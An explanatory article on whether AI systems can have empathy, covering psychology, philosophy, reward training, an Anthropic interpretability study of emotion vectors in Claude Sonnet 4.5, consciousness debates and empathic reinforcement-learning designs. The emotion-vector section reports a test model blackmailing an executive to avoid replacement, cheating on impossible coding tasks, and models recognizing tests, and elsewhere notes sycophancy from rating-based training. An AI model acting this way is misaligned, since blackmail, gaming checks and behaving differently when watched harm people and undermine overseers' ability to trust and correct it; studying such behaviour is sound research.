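# Empathy in AI systems: whether machines can or should have it, whose interests it would cover, and how it could be measured

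## What empathy is and what it means for a machine to have it

Empathy is the capacity to understand what another person is thinking or feeling, to share the feeling, and to care how that person fares. Psychologists and philosophers use the word for any one of these or for several together. People now also apply it to machines, such as chatbots that answer someone in grief, robots that work in care homes, and AI systems that advise companies and governments. Whether a machine can have empathy, and whether anyone should want it to, depends a good deal on which meaning the speaker intends.

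A regional government deciding when to close a coal plant might ask an adviser, human or machine, for a date. An adviser without empathy could competently compare the cost of running the plant with the cost of replacement power, check the legal deadlines, estimate the odds of a strike, and name the cheapest year. It would consider the workers only as a strike risk and the families downwind only as a possible lawsuit. An empathic adviser would do the same analysis and also find out what each date means for the people affected. A fitter two years short of his pension could lose something that an apprentice would not. A child with asthma would benefit from each year the plant closes sooner but won't be at the public hearing. The empathic adviser would treat these facts as reasons in themselves to move the date or change the terms, perhaps by closing the dirtiest unit first or paying the fitter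 for his last two years. Both advisers might still name the same year, but harm to these people could change the empathic adviser's advice even without the risk of a strike or lawsuit.

### Reading, sharing and caring

The adviser's work draws on abilities that psychologists distinguish. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else is thinking or feeling. Affective empathy is feeling something like what someone else feels, because they feel it. Empathic concern is being moved to protect or improve someone else's welfare. Compassion usually means the same as empathic concern, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy* limits the word to serious misfortunes, which would exclude a paper cut.

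A torturer who notices which threat frightens his prisoner most, and uses it, has cognitive empathy but no other kind. According to a common theory, psychopaths also understand other people normally but do not share their feelings, which would explain how they charm and manipulate. The evidence for the theory is mixed. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* compared prisoners' scores on a standard psychopathy checklist with their scores on a test of reading emotion from people's eyes. The two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.087, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), which fits the theory. But *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of many others, that found significant deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy. *Facial emotion recognition,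 empathy & psychopathic traits* cites further work that found no consistent deficit at all. Whether or not the theory is right, if such a torturer is possible, then it is possible to understand what someone feels without caring about them.

Affective empathy appears in nearly pure form when a cinema audience tenses with a hunted man on the screen, since there is nobody to rescue. Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014) argue in *Empathy*, a review of how researchers define the term, that empathy for a fictional person works much like empathy for a real one. Affective empathy always involves some understanding, because the viewers have to grasp that the fear is the man's and not their own.

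A person can feel empathic concern for someone without sharing their feelings, and with very little understanding of them. A father walking a screaming baby at three in the morning may not know what is wrong, and he does not feel what the baby feels, but he wants the baby to be all right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough to produce concern. If so, a machine might be capable of concern even if it shares nobody's pain.

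Now suppose that a second baby, in the next cot, starts to cry because the first one is crying. This is emotional contagion. *Self-regulation and Beyond*, a paper on infants and their caregivers, explains that this falls short of empathy because the second baby feels sad itself rather than responding to sadness it perceives in someone else. Experimenters have played newborns the cry of another newborn and, for comparison, white noise, monkey cries and recordings of the infant's own cry, all at the same volume. According to *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, the newborns generally cried soonest when they heard the other newborn. Some researchers doubt that this response is emotional. *Contagious Crying Revisited*, a study of more than 300 infants in Uganda and the United Kingdom, leaves open whether babies catch the distress or merely dislike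 the noise.

Seeing another person suffer can also cause distress for oneself rather than concern for the sufferer. Psychologists call this personal distress. For example, a visitor might leave a hospital ward because he cannot bear the groaning. Personal distress can grow out of affective empathy, so sharing more of someone's pain does not reliably lead to more concern for them. People who feel a sufferer's pain too strongly may become too overwhelmed to attend to the sufferer, and those in the helping professions sometimes burn out.

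Sympathy overlaps with empathic concern, and many psychologists treat the two words as one. Hein and Singer, whom Cuff and colleagues quote, define empathizing as feeling *as* the other does and sympathizing as feeling *for* the other. In ordinary use, though, sympathy need not include any motivation to act. A man who reads that a factory has closed can sympathize with the workers and then simply turn the page. *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, records that sympathy can also mean agreement. Empathy does not imply agreement. The adviser on the coal plant can understand exactly why the owner dreads an early closure and still think the owner is wrong.

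Politeness requires none of these states. A call-centre worker who reads "I'm so sorry to hear that" from a card while thinking about something else has been polite. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith considered it only a lapse of manners to seem unmoved by a companion's joy, but "real and gross inhumanity" not to look serious about his afflictions. As Smith words it, even the more serious duty is about facial expression.

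In people, these responses tend to occur together. At a friend's funeral, a mourner may catch the mood of the room, imagine what the parents feel, grieve for them, and fret about the afternoon's work within a minute. Cognitive and affective empathy also affect each other, and how someone thinks about another person's situation can strengthen or weaken what they feel. Still, there is decent evidence that the two are distinct. Cuff and colleagues point to brain-imaging studies that link them to different regions, and to research on autistic people, who often have trouble working out what others feel but share feelings about as much as anyone else. There is no particular reason to expect a machine to have all of these abilities together, so it is unsafe to infer one from another as people do with each other.

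### From sympathy to forty-three definitions

Before the twentieth century, "sympathy" was the English word for nearly all of this. In *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume used it for the way people take on one another's feelings and opinions. We see the outward signs of a feeling in someone's face or talk, and the signs give us an idea of the feeling. The idea then becomes so lively that it turns into the feeling itself. Hume thought that this liveliness comes from our constant and vivid sense of ourselves, which enlivens our ideas of whatever is related to us. Sympathy therefore works best with family and neighbours, and with people who share our manners, country or language. The same tendency would be a bias in an adviser on the coal plant, since the fitter in the next street would count for more than a farmer abroad whose harvest depends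 on the climate.

Adam Smith thought that sympathy works mainly through imagination. When our brother is on the rack, he wrote, we can't learn what he suffers through our senses, and can form an idea of it only by picturing ourselves in his place. If that is right, sympathy depends more on the other person's situation than on the emotion they show, and Smith gave good examples of this. We tend to side against a furious man until we learn what provoked him, and we pity someone who has lost his reason even while he laughs and sings. Smith extended the word "sympathy" to fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy, and he proposed checking our sympathy against the view of an imagined impartial spectator.

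In 1909, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced "empathy" as a translation of *Einfühlung* ("feeling into"), a term from German writing on art. Writers had used the term to explain why a sunset's beauty seems as directly visible as its redness. They thought that observers project their own inner experience onto the object they see. Theodor Lipps extended the idea from objects to people. He held that someone who sees an angry face instinctively tends to imitate it, does not notice this tendency, and so sees the anger as being in the face.

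Psychologists then took the term in two directions. Researchers studying how people read other minds defined empathy as an intellectual grasp of someone's condition. Researchers studying why people help one another defined it as an emotion, at times so loosely that envy and delight in another's misfortune would have qualified, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Definitions have become stricter since the 1980s, but they still differ. Cuff and colleagues collected forty-three of them and found that they differed on eight points, including whether empathy is automatic and whether it has to show in behaviour. Hall and Schwartz analysed more than 400 research articles and concluded, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), that the concept had become more confusing over time.

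Researchers disagree about how closely the two people's feelings have to match. Suppose a child is playing happily, unaware that doctors have found a serious illness, and an onlooker who knows of the diagnosis feels sad. On a strict definition, the onlooker's sadness is not empathy, because the child is not sad. On the psychologist Martin Hoffman's definition it is, because the sadness fits the child's situation better than the onlooker's own. An AI system that mirrors its user's mood would do well by the strict definition, but it would be cheerful with the child's parents if they had not yet heard the diagnosis.

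Competing definitions of empathy are proposals about how to use the word, so no experiment can decide between them, but a careful speaker can say which one they are using. *Understanding A.I.* (Schmetkamp, 2020), a philosophical paper on empathy with robots, mentions a research project on social robots that includes helpful behaviour in its definition of empathy. Philosophers usually leave it out, so the same robot could count as empathetic under one definition but not the other.

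### What "this AI has empathy" can claim

Someone who says an AI system has empathy may mean that it expresses empathy, so that its words or behaviour convey understanding and care, whatever produces them. This is the easiest meaning to check, since anyone can read the replies or watch the robot. Aulbach (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, ethics and empathy*, describes Pepper, a robot with a face and arms that recognizes basic human emotions and greets customers in banks and restaurants. Aulbach notes that computer scientists treat recognizing, understanding and expressing emotion as separate problems. A machine can therefore be good at one and poor at another. For example, it can give a sympathetic reply without understanding what the person feels.

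A different claim is that the system's choices respond to the welfare of others. Warm language is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A program that allocates donor kidneys may give great weight to how long each patient would live with a transplant without ever producing a kind sentence. One can test the claim by changing what is at stake for somebody, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the choice changes. It also has to change in the right direction, since a torturer's choices respond to his victim's welfare too. And the test needs cases in which helping people doesn't also serve another goal, such as profit. An online shop's recommendation system may seem to care about its customers as long as satisfied customers spend more. To tell whether it does, one has to look at what it recommends when a customer would be better off buying nothing.

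The last and strongest of the three claims is that the system feels something. Affective empathy in the full sense requires this, because a machine must be able to feel in order to share a feeling. Schmetkamp gives the example of Sophia, a humanoid robot with 60 facial expressions, and holds that such robots have no subjective experience. Aulbach quotes marketing researchers who expect machines to behave "just as though" they could experience emotions. Such behaviour would show that a machine expresses empathy very well, but not whether it feels anything or how it would choose when two people's interests conflict.

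All of this depends on cognitive empathy, because a system that misreads people will express the wrong thing and protect the wrong interest. But a swindler can use accurate reading as well as a nurse can, so a high score on an emotion-recognition test does not by itself support any of the three claims.

### Language models and reward

Most chatbots that people now describe as empathic are language models, which are AI systems that developers first train to predict text. They give the model a passage, and it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. They then adjust the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that did come next. After training on a vast amount of human writing, the model can continue a letter of condolence, a legal brief or a quarrel.

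The developers then train the model further to act as an assistant. Much of this training uses reward, a score that the system adjusts itself to maximize. Typically, the model writes several replies to the same message, and either human raters compare them or a second model, trained to predict the raters' preferences, scores them. An algorithm then changes the model's internal numbers to make replies like the higher-rated ones more likely, and the process repeats. Suppose a woman whose father has just died asks about probate forms. If raters prefer replies that acknowledge her loss before explaining the forms, the model will learn to acknowledge the loss first.

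The reward is only a proxy for what the developers want. Raters score what they can see, so they may score a pleasing reply above a helpful one. Training on those scores can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their interests. Developers can also reward other things, such as correct answers or obedience to written principles. No step of the training depends on whether the model feels anything.

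### Comforting one person and deciding among many

The reply to the grieving woman involves one person, who is present and can object if it is wrong for her. Being kind to her usually takes nothing from anyone else. The date for the coal plant affects a great many people, most of them absent, and some will gain and others lose however the recommendation is worded. A system can speak gently to the fitter whichever year it recommends, so he can't tell from its gentleness how much weight it gave his pension.

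Aulbach draws a related contrast between "ethics in the large", which looks at effects on society, and "ethics in the small", which looks at the individual. She reports the hope that emotion recognition will let even very large systems take each person's circumstances into account. This would help in the case of the coal plant, because the fitter could tell an adviser things that a spreadsheet of wages would not show. It would not help much with the conflict between the fitter, who wants two more years, and the child's parents, who want the plant shut tomorrow. Even an adviser that understood both perfectly would need some view of whose interests count and how to weigh them.

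Developers shape how a conversational AI system responds to people. If the system gives most weight to the user, it will reproduce the partiality that Hume described, favouring the user as a person favours a near neighbour. When the plant's manager is the user, the answer will take account of the child downwind only if the system includes her interests without being asked.

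## Can a machine empathize?

The usual argument that machines cannot empathize goes like this:

1. Empathy requires feeling.
2. Feeling requires consciousness, or a living body with something at stake.
3. AI systems have neither.
4. So AI systems cannot empathize.

The argument is valid, but what it rules out depends on the kind of empathy. Affective empathy requires feeling by definition, so the dispute there is about what goes on inside AI systems. Cognitive empathy does not require feeling, since a torturer can understand a victim's pain without sharing it. It is less clear whether empathic concern requires feeling, and this kind of empathy matters most for an adviser whose recommendation will leave someone worse off.

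### Does empathy require feeling?

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn thinks that empathy requires feeling. In an article that Stuff republished, she sets three conditions for genuine empathy. First, the empathizer must feel what it is like to have the other person's emotion. Second, the empathizer must have that emotion only because the other person does, and it must suit the other person's situation better than the empathizer's own. Third, the empathizer must be at least dimly aware that the emotion concerns someone else, which separates empathy from the contagious crying of small children. According to Misselhorn, artificial systems do not know what it is like to feel anything, so they cannot share a feeling, and there is no point in asking whether they meet the other two conditions.

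She compares such systems with the popular idea of a psychopath, who imitates empathy to manipulate people. She adds that the comparison is imperfect because a psychopath chooses his own purposes, whereas designers choose the machine's. They may want drivers to stay calm, pupils to study harder, or voters to prefer a certain candidate. This difference weakens the comparison a good deal. A psychopath is frightening because he doesn't care what happens to his victim, but designers could train a machine to protect the people it deals with even if it shares nobody's feelings.

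Misselhorn, however, would object even if the machine were used for good purposes. She argues that a lonely or mentally ill person has a claim to the attention of someone who can really understand. Anyone who provides a machine instead treats that person as an object, by assuming it makes no difference whether anybody is listening. Her argument is about what we owe to patients, and she assumes that the machine feels nothing.

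Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather make a related case about healthcare in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2022). They think the obstacle is one of principle, so better data and engineering would not remove it. Tagesson and Stenseke explain in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024) that the obstacle is AI's lack of lived experience. AI can detect that a patient is afraid, but it has no fear of its own, so it cannot share the patient's. How much a patient would lose depends partly on what shared feeling does for a doctor. If a doctor's unease prompts her to ask one more question, a machine would need something else to prompt it, and trials could show whether it has anything that works as well.

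In a 2023 letter to *Nature Human Behaviour*, the psychologist Anat Perry observed that people like an AI's empathic messages until they learn that an AI wrote them. She gives two reasons. The first is that nobody is sharing their pain or joy. A chatbot mimics empathy very well, she says in Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, but it "doesn't feel anything with you". The second is that people have limited time and emotional energy, so someone who spends them on you shows that you matter, and may be someone you can count on later. A chatbot's attention doesn't show this, because it will answer anyone at any hour.

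Perry is probably right about what recipients learn from effort, but empathy itself does not seem to require effort. A nurse who easily feels for her patients does not empathize less than a colleague who finds it exhausting. Tagesson and Stenseke cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic, and more likely to hug a member of another group. The people they hugged would be unlikely to call that empathy fake if they knew about this belief. Tagesson and Stenseke also argue that the recipient's opinion doesn't settle the matter, since a mother's empathy has value even if her child doubts it. They don't claim that AI has affective empathy or empathic concern, and they think it is reasonable to question whether it has either.

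Tagesson and Stenseke hope for personalized algorithms that would each treat one person as more important than any other. They expect that users would then find the care authentic. They may well be right, but they also cite a study in which people judged an AI more empathetic simply because researchers had led them to believe its motives were caring. If changing people's beliefs is enough to make an AI seem empathetic, that impression is poor evidence about the machine.

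The father with the screaming baby shows that empathic concern, at least, does not depend on shared feeling. But he presumably still feels something, such as worry or tenderness, so a defender of the argument can say that concern requires some feeling. The answer to that depends on whether an emotion can exist without a feeling.

### Emotion without feeling

Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, argues that some can. He describes a "naïve argument" that machines have no emotions because emotions require feelings and machines can't feel. A "mature" version adds that feelings require consciousness, which machines lack. Vaidya rejects the premise that emotions require feelings, using anger as his example. Anger normally involves a characteristic feeling, bodily changes such as tension and a faster pulse, and a judgement that someone has done wrong. People trained in meditation or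 breathing exercises can reduce the feeling and calm the body while still judging that the other person wronged them. Vaidya says they are still angry. If he is right, neither the feeling nor the bodily changes are essential to anger, and what remains is a judgement, which a machine with general intelligence could make.

One objection is that the breathing exercises replace one kind of anger with another, each with its own feeling. Vaidya answers that this would create far too many kinds, since even a slight drop in heart rate would produce a new one. A more serious objection is that the exercises only make anger fainter, and that a person who feels nothing is no longer angry. Vaidya accepts that his view allows for anger without feeling. He thinks this is correct because the person keeps the judgement and may act on it later, at a better time.

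That answer is not very convincing. A man may still judge that his brother cheated him thirty years ago, and refuse to lend him money, long after he stopped being angry. So the judgement and the readiness to act on it do not seem to be enough for anger. Vaidya's treatment of fear has a similar problem. Vaidya says that someone who is terrified on a bridge he knows to be safe has the feelings typical of fear but not fear itself, though that person would probably say he was afraid.

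Even if Vaidya is right about anger, his argument doesn't show that a machine could have affective empathy, which essentially involves a feeling, as he concedes rage does. His argument gives more support to the possibility of empathic concern in machines. Someone who judges that another person's welfare matters, and reliably acts on that judgement, has much of what we want from concern, whether or not we decide that concern also requires a feeling. Vaidya claims only that the familiar argument needs closer examination, not that he has proved machines can have emotions.

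### The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

If part of an emotion is a state that links situations to behaviour, researchers can look for such states inside a machine. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a search for them in the company's own language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the paper, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they started with a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".

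While a language model processes text, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, twelve on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal state, starting at the fiftieth word fragment of each story, where the emotion should have become apparent. Then they calculated, for example:

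vector for "afraid" = average state in the "afraid" stories − average state across all the emotions

They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral dialogues. The result for each emotion is a vector, which one can think of as a direction. The vector is more active when the model's internal state lies further in that direction. The researchers could also steer the model by adding some of the vector to its internal state as it ran, then observe what it did differently.

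To check that the vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary, Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose in a message from a user who says he has just taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In another version, the user feels great, has no pain left and wants help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, even while the model was processing his cheerful message. So the model's state tracked his danger rather than his mood. This resembles Adam Smith's example of an onlooker's pity for a madman who laughs, though Smith's onlooker feels the pity.

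In a further experiment, on preferences, the researchers wrote 64 activities and had the model choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They turned the choices into scores with the Elo method, which is used to rate chess players. The activity "be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. The more active the "blissful" vector was while the model read an activity, the higher that activity tended to score (a correlation of 0.71). The relation was reversed for the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

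These correlations could have arisen without the vectors having any effect, so the researchers used the vectors to steer the model as it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Of the 35 vectors they tried, those that had correlated most strongly with the model's choices also changed those choices most.

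The "loving" vector is the most relevant to empathy. When a user writes "Everything is just terrible right now", it becomes active before and during the model's sympathetic reply. Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote eight messages that call for a reply with a different emotion from the user's, such as one from a user who has had chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing. In all eight, the "loving" vector was more active at the start of the reply than at the end of the user's message. Across the emotions, activity at those two points was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11), so the model was not simply copying the user's emotion.

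The model also represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other party's. This resembles Misselhorn's requirement that an empathizer know whose feeling it is, though the model may not feel anything. It uses the same two representations for any pair of speakers, including characters in a story, so neither is specific to the assistant.

Steering the model by adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made it more sycophantic, and subtracting these vectors made it harsher. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. With the "loving" vector added, it referred to the user's gift and advised painting "with intention". The "loving" vector therefore seems closer to warmth than to concern for the user's welfare, since concern would have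 included telling the painter the truth.

Other vectors affected how the model treated people. In one scenario, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that the company is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail in this test. Adding the "desperate" vector also made the model cheat more on impossible programming tasks, sometimes with no trace of emotion in what it wrote.

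### What the study leaves open

Sofroniew and colleagues say their results do not show that the model feels anything. They use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They note that, unlike a person, the model has no heartbeat or hormones. A person who has had terrible news also stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas these representations mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a more lasting emotional state and found no convincing evidence of one, although they could not rule it out.

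Anthropic, which sells Claude, carried out the study itself. Outside researchers cannot repeat the steering experiments without access to the model's internal state, and Anthropic has not released the original stories. Other researchers have found similar directions for emotion in other language models, which makes the basic finding more credible, but they have not confirmed the figures for Sonnet 4.5.

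*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested part of the evidence with a much cruder method, which represents each word as a fixed list of numbers and averages these lists over a text, ignoring word order. The method detected which emotion a text conveyed with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also worked on new topics and on stories that never named the emotion. Success at picking out the right stories therefore doesn't show that a model grasps emotions any better than this method does. But the method cannot account for the Tylenol test, where the wording hardly changes, or for the effects of steering.

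*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that the vectors might represent situations rather than emotions. Stories about frightened characters are mostly about danger, so a vector labeled "afraid" could represent "this is dangerous" instead. If so, the Tylenol test shows only that the model recognizes an overdose. This would undermine any claim that the model shares a user's emotion, but it would matter much less to the user, who mainly needs the model to notice the overdose and say so.

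### Consciousness and the living body

In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust explains functional emotion by comparing it to memory. We have an experience when we remember something, and nobody supposes that a laptop has one when it retrieves a picture, yet we call both "memory". The evidence from Sonnet 4.5 is for functional emotion, which, like the laptop's memory, need not involve experience. Whether any AI system also feels emotion depends on whether it is conscious, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be that system.

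Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for foundational work on neural networks and wants developers to build AI that cares about people, thinks that some systems may already be conscious. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026), which cites an interview that *The Telegraph* published on 19 October 2026, reports his claim cautiously, saying that existing systems "may" have forms of consciousness and "could" have subjective experiences comparable to ours. In June, Cowen's *AI Isn’t Conscious. Neither Are We* (2026) described Hinton as believing that AI is conscious now, a belief that Cowen rejects.

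In the interview, Hinton referred to research suggesting that AI systems behave differently when they recognize that someone is testing them. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail tests because the final version too often recognized the scenario as a test. This ability is real and makes testing harder, but a system can detect signs of a test in much the same way as it detects signs of an overdose, and it doesn't need subjective experience to do either.

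On the day the interview appeared, *Nature* published a commentary by Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, who have studied consciousness through neuroscience and philosophy. In the passages that Science and Culture Today's *Common Sense from a Prestige Science Journal?* (2026) quotes, they call consciousness in today's digital, silicon-based AI "extraordinarily unlikely". They argue that intelligence is about doing things and consciousness is about feeling, so a system can have one without the other. They reject the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness on any hardware, because they think brains are more than computers made of meat. They also cite theories that say consciousness requires biological properties.

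Intelligence and consciousness are distinct, so a highly intelligent system need not be conscious. This does not show that any system is unconscious, so the case against machine consciousness rests mainly on claims about brains and biology. Seth, in *The illusion of conscious AI*, points out that a computer's software is separate from its hardware, whereas what a brain does cannot be cleanly separated from what it is made of. Living things also have what Seth calls "skin in the game" (quoted by Ball in *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn’t conscious*), because they must keep working to maintain themselves.

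*Only what is alive can be conscious* summarizes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's view that feelings originate as signals of success or failure in the effort to survive and flourish. Hunger, for instance, signals that an animal needs food. A language model has no comparable needs. Sofroniew and colleagues did find the "desperate" vector active when Claude was using up its allowance of text on a programming job, but running out would have left the job unfinished without damaging the machine.

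This view gives more reason to doubt empathy in today's chatbots than in machines generally. In 2019, Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft, vulnerable materials and having them regulate their own condition as living bodies do. They suggested that these robots might develop an equivalent of feelings. Such a machine might come to share someone's pain, but only if it could suffer itself, which is a reason to hesitate before building one.

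Critics reply that anyone who thinks biology is essential ought to say which biological mechanism matters and why technology could not reproduce it. *Does consciousness require biology?* makes this argument, and no answer has won general agreement. The experimental evidence is of limited help. The Brighter Side of News' *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* reports an analysis in *Neuron* by Hakwan Lau and colleagues. Many experiments compare brain activity when people consciously see something with activity when they don't. But the methods used to stop people from seeing it, such as flashing another image straight afterwards, often weaken the brain's processing of it generally. The results may therefore show how the brain handles information rather than what makes an experience conscious.

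We can ask other people what they feel, but a chatbot's answer is very weak evidence because, as Schneider explains in *Don’t mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, it learned to talk about inner life from the way we talk about ours. Specialists' predictions don't settle whether machines can feel either. *AI and Consciousness*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. The reasons for believing that today's language models are conscious are weak, so the argument's premise about AI systems is probably true of them. Concluding that no digital machine could ever feel would require a theory of consciousness that nobody has yet established.

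### Expression, choice and feeling

The argument from feeling applies only to the claim that an AI system feels something, not to whether it expresses empathy or whether its choices respond to people's welfare. If Misselhorn, Montemayor and colleagues or the *Nature* commentators are right about today's systems, no chatbot has affective empathy, but one could still write an excellent letter of condolence. Hinton's view also concerns feeling. Even if he is right, it does not follow that machines have affective empathy, because a conscious machine might feel something else, such as boredom, when it reads about a death in the family.

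Perry's point about effort concerns expressed empathy. It helps explain why kind words can mean less from a machine than the same words from a person, whatever the machine feels.

Vaidya offers some support for the claim about choices, because on his approach a machine might judge that someone's welfare matters, and act accordingly, without feeling anything. The study of Sonnet 4.5 shows that representations related to emotion can change a model's choices, but not that those choices follow people's welfare. The reply to the painter is evidence that warmth can work against a person's welfare. Sofroniew and colleagues also did not ask the model to choose between two people with conflicting interests, as an adviser on the coal plant would have to.

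## How concern for others is built into a system that makes decisions

A system will take people's welfare into account in its choices only if its design or training makes it do so. Most engineering called artificial empathy aims instead to respond to people's emotions. *Artificial Empathy Classification* (Tahir, Shah and Abu-Khalaf, 2023), a survey of the field, describes the standard workflow, in which a system recognizes an emotion from video or text, analyses it to choose a course of action, and responds. A chatbot built this way could tell the fitter at the coal plant how hard the news must be, but nothing in the workflow would make his pension affect the choice of closing date. Other researchers have tried to change a system's goals or how it represents other people, mostly in simulations far simpler than the decision to close a coal plant.

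### Adding others' welfare to the objective

The most direct method is to put other people into the number that the system tries to make as large as possible:

U = u_self + w₁û₁ + w₂û₂ + … + wₙûₙ

u_self measures how well an outcome serves the system's own goal, which for an adviser might be cheap electricity. Each û is an estimate of how good the outcome is for one other person, and each w is that person's welfare weight. If every weight is zero, the system is the adviser that considers the workers only as a strike risk.

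Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing the plant now rather than in two years is worth 6 to the company, 3 to the child with asthma and −10 to the fitter. If the child and the fitter each have a weight of 0.5, the total is 6 + 1.5 − 5 = 2.5, so the system recommends closing now. If the facts stay the same but each has a weight of 1, the total is 6 + 3 − 10 = −1, so it recommends waiting.

In experiments, designers usually choose the weights given to others' interests. Justifying those weights is harder, and depends on whether one person's gains can be compared with another's. A penalty can also set a weight implicitly. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) simulates a robot that shares a room with a cat. The robot earns 1 point for every step it keeps working, up to 500 steps, and one version loses 100 points for harming the cat. The penalty is therefore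 a fifth of the most the robot can earn by working, and that version learned to harm the cat less often. When developers train a system on human ratings instead, the raters' preferences determine the weights, which nobody writes down.

A simulation can supply these estimates by giving the system the true figure. Outside a simulation, the system might ask people, read their faces, or use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from what they do. None of these would tell the adviser much about the child downwind, who has not answered a survey or done anything from which to infer a goal.

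The method fails when the designer leaves someone out. A designer might include the cat but forget the neighbour's tortoise, and Bussmann and colleagues started by observing that nobody can list in advance every way a robot might hurt others. The method also fails when the estimate of welfare, û, differs from people's actual welfare, because the system maximizes the estimate. If û is a satisfaction score, pressing people to give a high score raises it as well as improving their lives does.

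### Imagining oneself in the other's place

Bussmann and colleagues wanted a robot that would spare the cat without a penalty for harming it. Their method extends deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates Q, the total reward that a system can expect if it takes a certain action in a certain situation. They gave the robot two such networks. The first estimates the robot's own prospects, and the second, the empathic one, chooses its actions. At each step:

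1. The robot takes the action that the empathic network rates highest.
2. It observes its reward and its new situation, and uses them to improve the first network.
3. The program constructs an imaginary situation in which the robot and the cat have swapped places.
4. The first network estimates how well the robot would do there. This figure stands in for the cat's welfare.
5. The program adjusts the empathic network towards a weighted average of the two:

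target = β × (the robot's reward + its expected future reward) + (1 − β) × (its expected future reward after the swap)

The designers set a parameter, β, which they call selfishness. When β is 1, the robot is an ordinary Q-learner, and when β is 0, it considers only its estimate of the cat's reward.

In the experiment, the cat wanders at random, and when it and the robot collide, the one above or to the right harms the other. Harm to the robot ends the run, while a harmed cat leaves the room. The cat is the only danger there, so an ordinary robot has a good reason to get rid of it. Over five runs of each version, less selfish robots harmed the cat less. They learned more slowly and at first survived for less time, but eventually they found ways to keep working without hurting it. Their reward did not refer to the cat, and they learned that collisions were bad from being hit themselves.

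A second experiment put a robot and a human in a space with nine batteries. For each of them, the first battery collected is worth 1.0, and each later one is worth 0.1 less than the one before. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4. If the two split them five and four, they get 4.0 and 3.4, or 7.4 in total, so hoarding is wasteful as well as unfair. The split was most equal when β was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot got fewer batteries than the human.

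The method goes wrong when the other party wants something different from what the agent wants. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into the wall, but a cat does not. A robot that expects 10 points for reaching a socket will also assign 10 points to getting the cat to one. The golden rule, which inspired the method, fails in the same way when two people disagree about whether a dish is delicious or disgusting. Adam Smith's onlooker, who imagines himself in his brother's place, has this problem too, though he at least has a body and a family of his own to draw on. An adviser that had only ever been rewarded for finishing reports would judge the fitter's situation by how many reports were finished, whatever the fitter needed.

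A smaller problem is that the estimate after the swap assumes the cat will act as cleverly as the robot would, although the cat moves at random. The program also gave the robot the cat's location even when the cat was out of sight, and the designers wrote the swap by hand. In a room with real people, a machine would have to work out both the people's locations and the swap for itself.

Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues address cases where agents want different things with a method called EMOTE. It uses the learning agent's own values as a reference for inferring a separate reward for the other agent. If one agent seeks green balls and the other seeks red ones, the first can treat red balls as worth to the other what green balls are worth to itself. This should work when the two agents want analogous things. It is less clear what an AI adviser could treat as its own equivalent of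 a person's pension.

### Coupling an agent's needs to another's

Christov-Moore and colleagues argued in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023) that machines which read feelings without sharing them tend towards sociopathic behaviour, and that robots need a kind of vulnerability of their own. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, who co-wrote that article, had proposed robots with this vulnerability in 2019. Yoshida and Man tested a version of the idea in simulation in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024).

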